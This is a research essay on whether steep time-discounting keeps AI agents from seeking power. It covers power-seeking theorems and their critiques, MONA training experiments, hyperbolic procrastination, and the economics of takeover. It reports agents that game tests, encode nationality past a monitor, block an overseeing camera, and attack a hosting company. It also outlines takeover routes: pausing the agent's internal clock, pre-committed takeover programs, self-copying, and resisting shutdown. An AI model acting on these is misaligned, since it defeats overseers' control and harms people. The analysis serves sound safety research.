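If seizing power takes 30 days and multiplies the agent's reward by 10, the agent does it only if its time constant τ is above 13 days. If it multiplies the reward by a million, the threshold falls to 2.2 days. The table gives the time constant above which the agent seizes power.

| Time needed to gain power | G = 10 | G = 1,000 | G = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 26 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
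| 30 days | 13 days | 4.3 days | 2.2 days |
| 1 year | 159 days | 53 days | 26 days |

With a γ of 0.5 per second, close to the estimates for mouse dopamine neurons, a 30-day plan would be worthwhile only if G had about 780,000 digits. No real prize is that large. Suppose the agent makes one gram of some product per second, and after seizing power could make an Earth's mass of it every second. G would then be about 6 × 10²⁷, and the agent would seize power only if doing so took less than about 92 seconds.

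An exponential discounter that declines to seek power today will also decline tomorrow if gaining power still takes 30 days. It also has no reason to make itself more patient, because the benefits would come in a future it hardly values. Developers could therefore begin with a very short time constant and lengthen it as they learned more about the agent.

This calculation assumes exponential discounting, and a hyperbolic discounter would give a distant prize far more weight. It also assumes that the agent chooses whichever option has the larger discounted reward, which may be false if its goals concern a more distant future than γ implies.

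### Why a patient agent would keep its options open

The calculation takes it for granted that power would increase the agent's reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked for how many goals this is true. They treated each way of assigning rewards to states as a possible goal, and studied the policies that are optimal for it. They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many goals:

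POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the state under the best policy, R(s) is the reward there, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two positions. The agent can stay in either position in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other each time it gets there. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one such number. Power in the right-hand room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. When γ is 0.9, power is about 0.59 at the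 position in the left-hand room where the agent can stay.

Turner and colleagues show that more goals favour the right-hand room by pairing each goal that favours the left with one that favours the right. They take any reward function that makes going left better and swap the rewards of the matching positions in the two rooms, which makes going right better. Some goals that favour the right remain unpaired.

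A similar argument applies to shutdown. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas an agent that stays alive can end up in thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising average reward would avoid dying under most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's usual score.

The comparison of the two rooms holds at every γ, but it requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, including the timing. Few environments meet that condition. The results that apply more widely, including the one about shutdown, are for agents that maximise average reward. For such an agent, only the places where it could end up matter, not what happens on the way. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power when γ is 1 also does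 so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. They leave open whether most goals would favour such actions at those values of γ.

A simplified example shows why a low γ can weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent can shut down now, or walk along a corridor of k positions to a hall with 99 places where it could stay. Every state again has a random reward between 0 and 1. The corridor averages 1/2 per step, and the best place in the hall averages 0.99. The chance that walking is better than shutting down works out as

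1/2 + 0.49 × γ^k

For a corridor of 50 positions, this is 97% when γ is 0.999 but only 50.3% when γ is 0.9. With no corridor, the hall is one step away and it is 99% at any γ above 0. Steep discounting makes the agent give less weight to options that take many steps to reach, but the agent still avoids shutdown when staying on brings more immediate reward.

An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a choice where such an action is best for only a third of random reward functions. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies, which real training rarely finds, in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1.

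### Objections to the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results give little support to the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He points out that the fear requires a much stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise value keeping its options open, but not enough to harm anyone.

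He also objects to counting goals as if nobody had chosen them. Suppose an agent can help an old woman, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the values of these four acts at random, helping has the highest value only a quarter of the time. We can infer almost nothing from this about an agent with even modest moral motivation. Developers don't pick reward functions at random either, so the proportion that favour power matters only if developers have little control over the goals their agents acquire. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to avoid ones that encourage power-seeking.

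Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, but if it would enter, developers have an easy way to retire it.

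A defender of the theorems could reply that an agent asked to cure a disease can't do so from inside Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on most useful goals being about the outside world, which is the older, informal argument for power-seeking, and the theorems add little to that argument.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning to model agents clever enough to overpower humanity. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli before Thorstad's critique, answers part of this objection by dropping the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any decision-maker that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. This includes every agent that chooses by the expected utility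 of outcomes. Thorstad replies that the claim that trained agents can be redirected in this way is still a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies its own prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

Thorstad stresses that a trained agent can internally pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This weakens the theorems, because training with a far-sighted reward may not produce a power-seeker. It also weakens the case for steep discounting as a safeguard, since an agent trained with a short-sighted reward may still seek power.

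His objections to counting don't affect the threshold calculation, which concerns one agent and one prize. The theorems he examines also fit the view that long horizons are the problem. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), an agent strips resources from regions of the universe it doesn't care about whenever this lets it gain more elsewhere. That agent adds up its utility over a fixed number of steps without discounting, so it values a gain from those resources equally whether it comes early or late.

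### Limiting the horizon in training

One way to shorten an agent's horizon is to stop counting reward after a fixed date. Suppose the agent in the threshold calculation has T days left. Carrying on earns T, and seizing power earns (T − d) × G, so the agent seizes power only if

T > d × G/(G − 1)

When gaining power takes 30 days, T has to be above 33.3 days if G is 10, and just over 30 days if G is a million. The plan is never worthwhile for an agent with 30 days or less, however large G is. A discount doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough G always outweighs it. But the agent also has no reason to do anything useful whose benefits come after the date.

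Myopic training goes further and reinforces each action only for its immediate or near-term results. At the extreme, γ is 0, and an agent could not learn most kinds of valuable work unless the foresight came from somewhere else.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting it from an overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

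immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. It works like the extra rewards that led an agent with a γ of 0 down the corridor to its goal. If the overseer's estimates are perfect, the agent learns the optimal policy. If they accurately predict how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise a strategy that nobody understands could earn approval by producing results that look good. Under MONA, training reinforces a step towards gaining power only if the overseer thinks at the time that it is a good idea, or if it earns immediate reward.

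Farquhar and colleagues tested this on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same feedback.

In the first test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they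 think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers generated the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and their finances 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agent averaged more.

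A monitor hardly ever caught the ordinary agent mentioning nationality, because the agent had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but made little difference to the MONA agent's.

The third test is the closest to power-seeking, because the agent can disable the device that oversees it. On a 4 × 4 grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. It blocked the camera more often at longer horizons. When the researchers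 added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still performed well at some horizons without any hacking.

In this grid the approval came from a program that already had the right solution. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not that human overseers could give good enough approval for difficult work. The researchers also report a failed experiment with agents bidding in auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but neither produced stable collusion.

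MONA's protection disappeared when the researchers let approval depend on outcomes. In the loan task, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on the copy's decision. The agent again learned to slip nationality into the summary, this time to influence the copy.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. An agent might find a dangerous plan by accident if every step looks good, or it might already have long-range goals from other training. MONA can also reduce performance. An overseer would probably not have approved a winning move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for current systems.

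### What carries over to a brain-like AGI

The threshold calculation applies to a brain-like AGI only if the AGI maximises its discounted reward. If it instead chooses plans because it finds the thought of them appealing, we have to replace γ^d with the fraction of its appeal that the prize keeps at a distance of d. If a prize 30 days away keeps a tenth of its appeal, the plan becomes attractive once G is above about 10, even if the AGI's neurons discount over seconds.

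Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on the same assumption and also assume that the agent is optimal. The extension to agents that someone can redirect is more relevant, since programmers would write the AGI's reward function. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli compare changing an agent's reward function to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. The comparison suits a brain-like AGI well, but it is speculation about how such a system would learn.

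MONA limits what training reinforces, so it doesn't assume that the agent tries to maximise reward, but it does require engineers to block every route by which later results could reinforce earlier actions. A brain-like AGI would go on learning throughout its life, partly by passing value back from each moment to the one before, which it couldn't do with γ set to 0. An innate desire for approval wouldn't reproduce MONA either. People often approve of an action after seeing how it turned out, and the AGI could make plans to win their approval next year.

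A legal limit on planning wouldn't depend on how the AGI learns. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to make them, and make reporting mandatory. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this once the agents are capable enough. *Position* (2025) also warns of existential risks from agents that plan, but proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions an agent carries out autonomously.

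A regulator would have to measure an agent's goal horizon rather than look up its γ. An agent trained with MONA has a γ of 0 but may still carry out long plans that its overseer likes. If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, the measurement would be least reliable for the most capable agents, because they might hide an interest in the distant future.

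## The case that steep discounting would not be enough

The threshold calculation doesn't apply to an agent that discounts hyperbolically, as people and animals roughly do.

### A hyperbolic agent wants power, but not today

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per day and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, so that a reward loses half its value in a day. It can spend 30 days gaining power, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 10 units per day. The sum of hyperbolic weights grows without limit, so we have to stop counting somewhere, say after ten years, or 3,650 days. The two options are worth

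Carrying on: ∫₀^3650 1/(1 + t) dt = ln 3651 ≈ 8.2

Seizing power: 10 × ∫₃₀^3650 1/(1 + t) dt = 10 × (ln 3651 − ln 31) ≈ 47.7

The agent strongly prefers to seize power, and it would prefer to do so whenever more than about 44 days remain. An exponential agent with a time constant τ of one day would carry on instead, because it values carrying on at 1 and seizing power at 10 × e^(−30), about a trillionth.

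However, the hyperbolic agent would rather not start immediately. If it first carries on for s days, the plan is worth

ln(1 + s) + 10 × [ln 3651 − ln(31 + s)]

This is largest when 1/(1 + s) = 10/(31 + s), which gives s = 21/9, or about 2.3 days. Waiting that long raises the plan's value from 47.7 to 48.2. But after 2.3 days the agent faces the same choice again, and the best time to start is another 2.3 days away. An agent that doesn't foresee this never starts, and over ten years it earns 3,650 units instead of about 36,000.

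This procrastination is not a reliable safeguard. The agent's best wait before starting is d/(G − 1) − 1/k, where d is the time needed to gain power and G is the factor by which power multiplies the agent's reward. The agent waits only if G is less than 1 + kd, which is 31 here, so with a G of 100 it starts at once.

Procrastination also depends on whether an agent foresees its own self-control problems. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) calls people naive if they don't expect to have such problems in the future, and sophisticated if they predict them correctly. Even a mild bias towards the present can make naive people, but not fully sophisticated ones, put off a task indefinitely.

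Suppose, for example, that the power-seeking agent decides once a day whether to start. It would rather wait up to seven days than start now, but it would rather start now than wait eight. If it expects that not starting today would mean an eight-day delay, it starts today. A sophisticated agent can therefore settle on a start date at most a week away and keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter find something similar for their agent, which never cashes out if it ignores its future choices. If it takes them into account, it cashes out at the first or second step, although the theory doesn't determine which.

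Most agents would probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that for any degree of naivety, however small, there are tasks that a person will put off indefinitely. They also show that an attractive extra option can stop someone from doing a task they would otherwise have done. For example, our agent would immediately start a plan that took 5 days and multiplied its reward by 10. If it could also choose a plan that took 300 days and multiplied its reward by 100, it would prefer that one but want to start in two days. A naive agent would put off both plans for years.

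Training could remove the naivety. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) gives a procedure that turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one in at most T − 1 rounds for a problem with T periods. A brain-like AGI that learned from its own broken plans might also stop procrastinating, though the procedure isn't a model of how a brain learns.

The best reply is that engineers needn't copy hyperbolic discounting. They can give an agent an exponential discount, but then every part of the agent that influences its choices needs a short horizon. Suppose 99% of the weight in its decisions goes to values with a time constant of one day, and 1% to those with a time constant of 100 days. Carrying on is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. Seizing power is worth about 10 × 0.01 × 100 × e^(−0.3) = 7.4, so the agent would choose to seize power, though it would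 put off starting. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) makes the same point about an agent with two decision systems, where only the more patient system's discount rate matters for rewards far enough away.

### Whether an agent would change its own discounting

An agent whose preferences will reverse has a reason to stop its future self from changing the plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a hyperbolic agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going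 home is worth 0, so the agent goes home.

The naive agent gets −1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership and gets 0. Only an agent that can commit itself gets 1. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) calls this agent a pre-committer, because it chooses a plan once and then follows it. Similarly, an agent that wanted to seize power 2.3 days from now could write a program to start the takeover then, and make itself unable to cancel it.

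An AGI might also be able to rewrite its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, start from the common argument that an AI would normally protect its goals from change, since an AI with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But they point out that if an AI has time-inconsistent preferences, its future self will disagree with it even if nobody changes those preferences.

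In their example, an agent with k = 1 per day will choose on Tuesday between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. The agent can prevent this on Monday by changing its weights from 1/(1 + t) to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the values are still 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

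This solution would make the agent more patient as it aged. After m days, a reward would lose half its value over a further delay of 1 + m days. That delay would be one day at the start, 101 days after 100 days, and about a year after a year. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes such discounts, which give an agent a horizon roughly proportional to its age. An AGI that began with steep hyperbolic discounting could therefore fix its inconsistency and, within a year, be patient enough for plans that take months.

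Miller and Yampolskiy also discuss why an AGI might not rewrite itself. Its programmers might have made this impossible, or it might dislike being changed. It could instead control its future self by making that self less intelligent or giving it worse information, so that following the old plan would be safer than making a new one. It might also hide its ability to rewrite itself until people could no longer stop it. These arguments are about an ideally rational agent, and nobody has tested them on a capable system. Miller and Yampolskiy still urge programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to make them consistent.

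An exponential discounter has no reason to make itself more patient, because the discount is part of its objective. This counts against the view, held by some people, that a capable AI with any short horizon would notice the limitation and remove it.

The argument changes if a brain-like AGI has a low γ only in its learning rule, while its goals extend further into the future. If the learning rule gradually weakened the AGI's attachment to long-range plans, the AGI would have a reason to raise γ or stop the learning, much as someone might avoid a drug that would make them stop caring about their children. So a low γ is stable against self-modification only if it describes the agent's goals.

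### Quick and cheap routes to power

Steep discounting does not protect against power-seeking if an agent can gain power within its horizon. The agent need not want to rule the world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how a test they were taking was scored.

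Awareness of its own impatience wouldn't restrain an agent in such cases. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a model to show that people who are biased towards the present do immediately rewarding things too soon. People who foresee their own impatience procrastinate less, but they do immediately rewarding things even sooner.

A slow plan can also be cheap. The threshold calculation assumes that the agent earns nothing while it gains power, but it could leave the work to a program or to other people. Take an exponential agent with a time constant of one day and a plan that takes ten days. If the agent has to work on the plan full-time, G must be above e^10, or about 22,000. If starting the plan takes only one second, the agent gives up 1/86,400 of a day's reward, and the plan is worthwhile when

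(G − 1) × e^(−10) > 1/86,400

This requires a G of only about 1.25. The agent barely values the prize, but starting the plan costs even less.

Power can also grow in small steps. Suppose an agent can either use its resources to earn reward or invest them so that they grow at a rate g. Investing for T days multiplies the resources by e^(gT), while discounting with time constant τ multiplies their value by e^(−T/τ). Investing is worthwhile if g is above 1/τ, which means the resources double in less than about 0.69τ. For a time constant of one day, that is about 17 hours. Few businesses grow that quickly, but software that copies itself onto other computers might. If the same action brings both reward and resources, the agent gives up no reward by gaining resources, so it will accumulate power at any discount rate.

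An agent may even be able to shorten the delay it experiences. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, mentions in a footnote that an AI could stop and restart its internal clock. If γ applies only at steps when the agent is running, the agent could start a 30-day plan, suspend itself and resume when the plan had finished, so that the reward would be only a step or two away.

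The threat of shutdown can make a quick takeover more attractive. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent can pay a one-off cost C to take over, and afterwards earns r at every step with no risk of shutdown. Suppose that without a takeover people shut it down with probability p after each step. Taking over is then worthwhile if

γr/(1 − γ) − r/[1 − γ(1 − p)] > C

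With r = 1 and p = 1%, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a penalty of up to about 49 to take over, while an agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't take over even with no penalty. If p rises to 50%, the agent with γ = 0.9 would accept a penalty of up to about 7. Steep discounting therefore helps least when people are about to switch the agent off. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it overstates the penalty that an agent would accept if it might fail.

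Developers can respond by limiting an agent's access to other computers, requiring human approval for large purchases and stopping it from running unsupervised programs. Power then takes longer to gain, which increases d, and the agent must give up more reward to gain it. These precautions also help with a patient agent, but a patient agent has more reason to spend months getting round them.

### Threats, promises and waiting

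An impatient agent is hard to deter with a distant punishment. If the agent discounts with a time constant of one day, a penalty that arrives after ten days has to be about 22,000 times as large as the immediate gain from misbehaving. Offering the agent a share of future profits in return for good behaviour would also have little effect, because it would value a payment next month at almost nothing.

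Even certain shutdown would be a weak deterrent, because the agent's whole future is worth only one day's reward to it. It would break a rule for an immediate gain of two days' reward even if people were sure to switch it off afterwards. An agent with a time constant of 1,000 days would need a gain of more than 1,000 days' reward. But the impatient agent would give up no more than a day's reward to avoid shutdown, so it has less reason to resist it.

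Rewards and penalties that arrive quickly would still work on an agent that discounts steeply. *Scheming AIs* points out that an agent that cares only about reward within its episode would have an incentive to report other AIs' takeover plans if doing so earned it more reward before the episode ended. Agents with long-term goals might prefer to join the takeover attempt.

Impatience also makes an agent less willing to wait for a better opportunity. Suppose an attempt to gain a single prize has a 10% chance of success today and a 90% chance in a week. An exponential agent with a time constant of one day multiplies the later chance by e^(−7), which gives about 0.08%, so if it tries at all, it tries today. It would probably fail, and the attempt would warn people about its goals. A patient agent would wait, as in the scenario where an AGI hides its abilities until it can win. However, failed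 attempts can still do serious harm, and whether an agent waits again depends on the shape of its discount curve. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day divides the later chance by 8, which gives about 11%, so it prefers to wait.

Carlsmith suggests in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that short-sighted agents are also more likely to give up power once they have finished with it. This would make some mistakes easier to reverse. But an agent that doesn't value what happens next month also has little reason to avoid causing a disaster then, and it could do permanent damage before it gave up power.

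### Why developers would want longer horizons

A company that wants an AI to run a factory or develop a drug needs it to work toward results that are months away. If an agent discounts with a time constant of one day and could get 1 unit of reward per day elsewhere, it would work on a 30-day project only if the reward at the end were above ten trillion units. Carlsmith expects demand for agents with longer horizons because people and institutions have long-term goals, though he notes that short-sighted systems can do parts of long tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of myopic training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many of the uses people want.

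It proposes that an overseer approve each step, as in MONA, so that even an agent with a γ of 0 can help to finish a long project. This is a good answer to the claim that short-sighted agents must be useless, but a weaker answer to commercial pressure. If a company can easily measure results, such as sales or working software, training on those results may be cheaper than paying experts to judge every step.

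The company could save money by having another AI give the approval. But that AI would need the foresight the agent lacks, so its goals and horizon would raise the same concerns. If the approving AI also learned from how projects turned out, MONA's protection would weaken.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid long-term hacks either. Farquhar and colleagues describe shortening the horizon as a way to trade performance for safety, but show that it doesn't always make an agent safer. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 now and 100 at the third step, while option B gives only a reward of 5 at the second step. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses A, one that looks two steps ahead chooses B, and one that looks three steps ahead chooses A again. If A were a harmful hack, the agent with the shortest horizon would choose it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is very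 unlikely in practice, because without planning it is hard to find a strategy that looks good for a long time but is actually bad.

Competition would still push developers to make agents that look further ahead and so perform better. A company that kept its agents short-sighted could lose customers to one that didn't, unless the law applied the same limit to both.

### When steep discounting would help

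Steep discounting would be most useful in an early AGI that developers wanted to study before giving it long projects. For it to work, the discounting would have to be exponential, run on a clock the AGI couldn't control, and apply to the AGI's goals as well as its learning rule. Gaining power would also have to take many time constants and reduce the AGI's reward throughout, and its short-term goals would have to be safe to pursue.

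An agent with a short planning horizon could have badly mistaken goals about the distant future without acting on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead, so it never develops new capabilities that would benefit it only after those N steps. If its reward function is wrong about events that can happen only in the far future, the error has no immediate effect on safety. Developers could find and correct such errors in the meantime.

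Developers would also have to keep checking how quickly the agent could gain power, because the longest safe time constant is proportional to the time the agent would need to gain it. So they might have to shorten an agent's horizon as it became more capable, just when customers wanted to give it longer projects.
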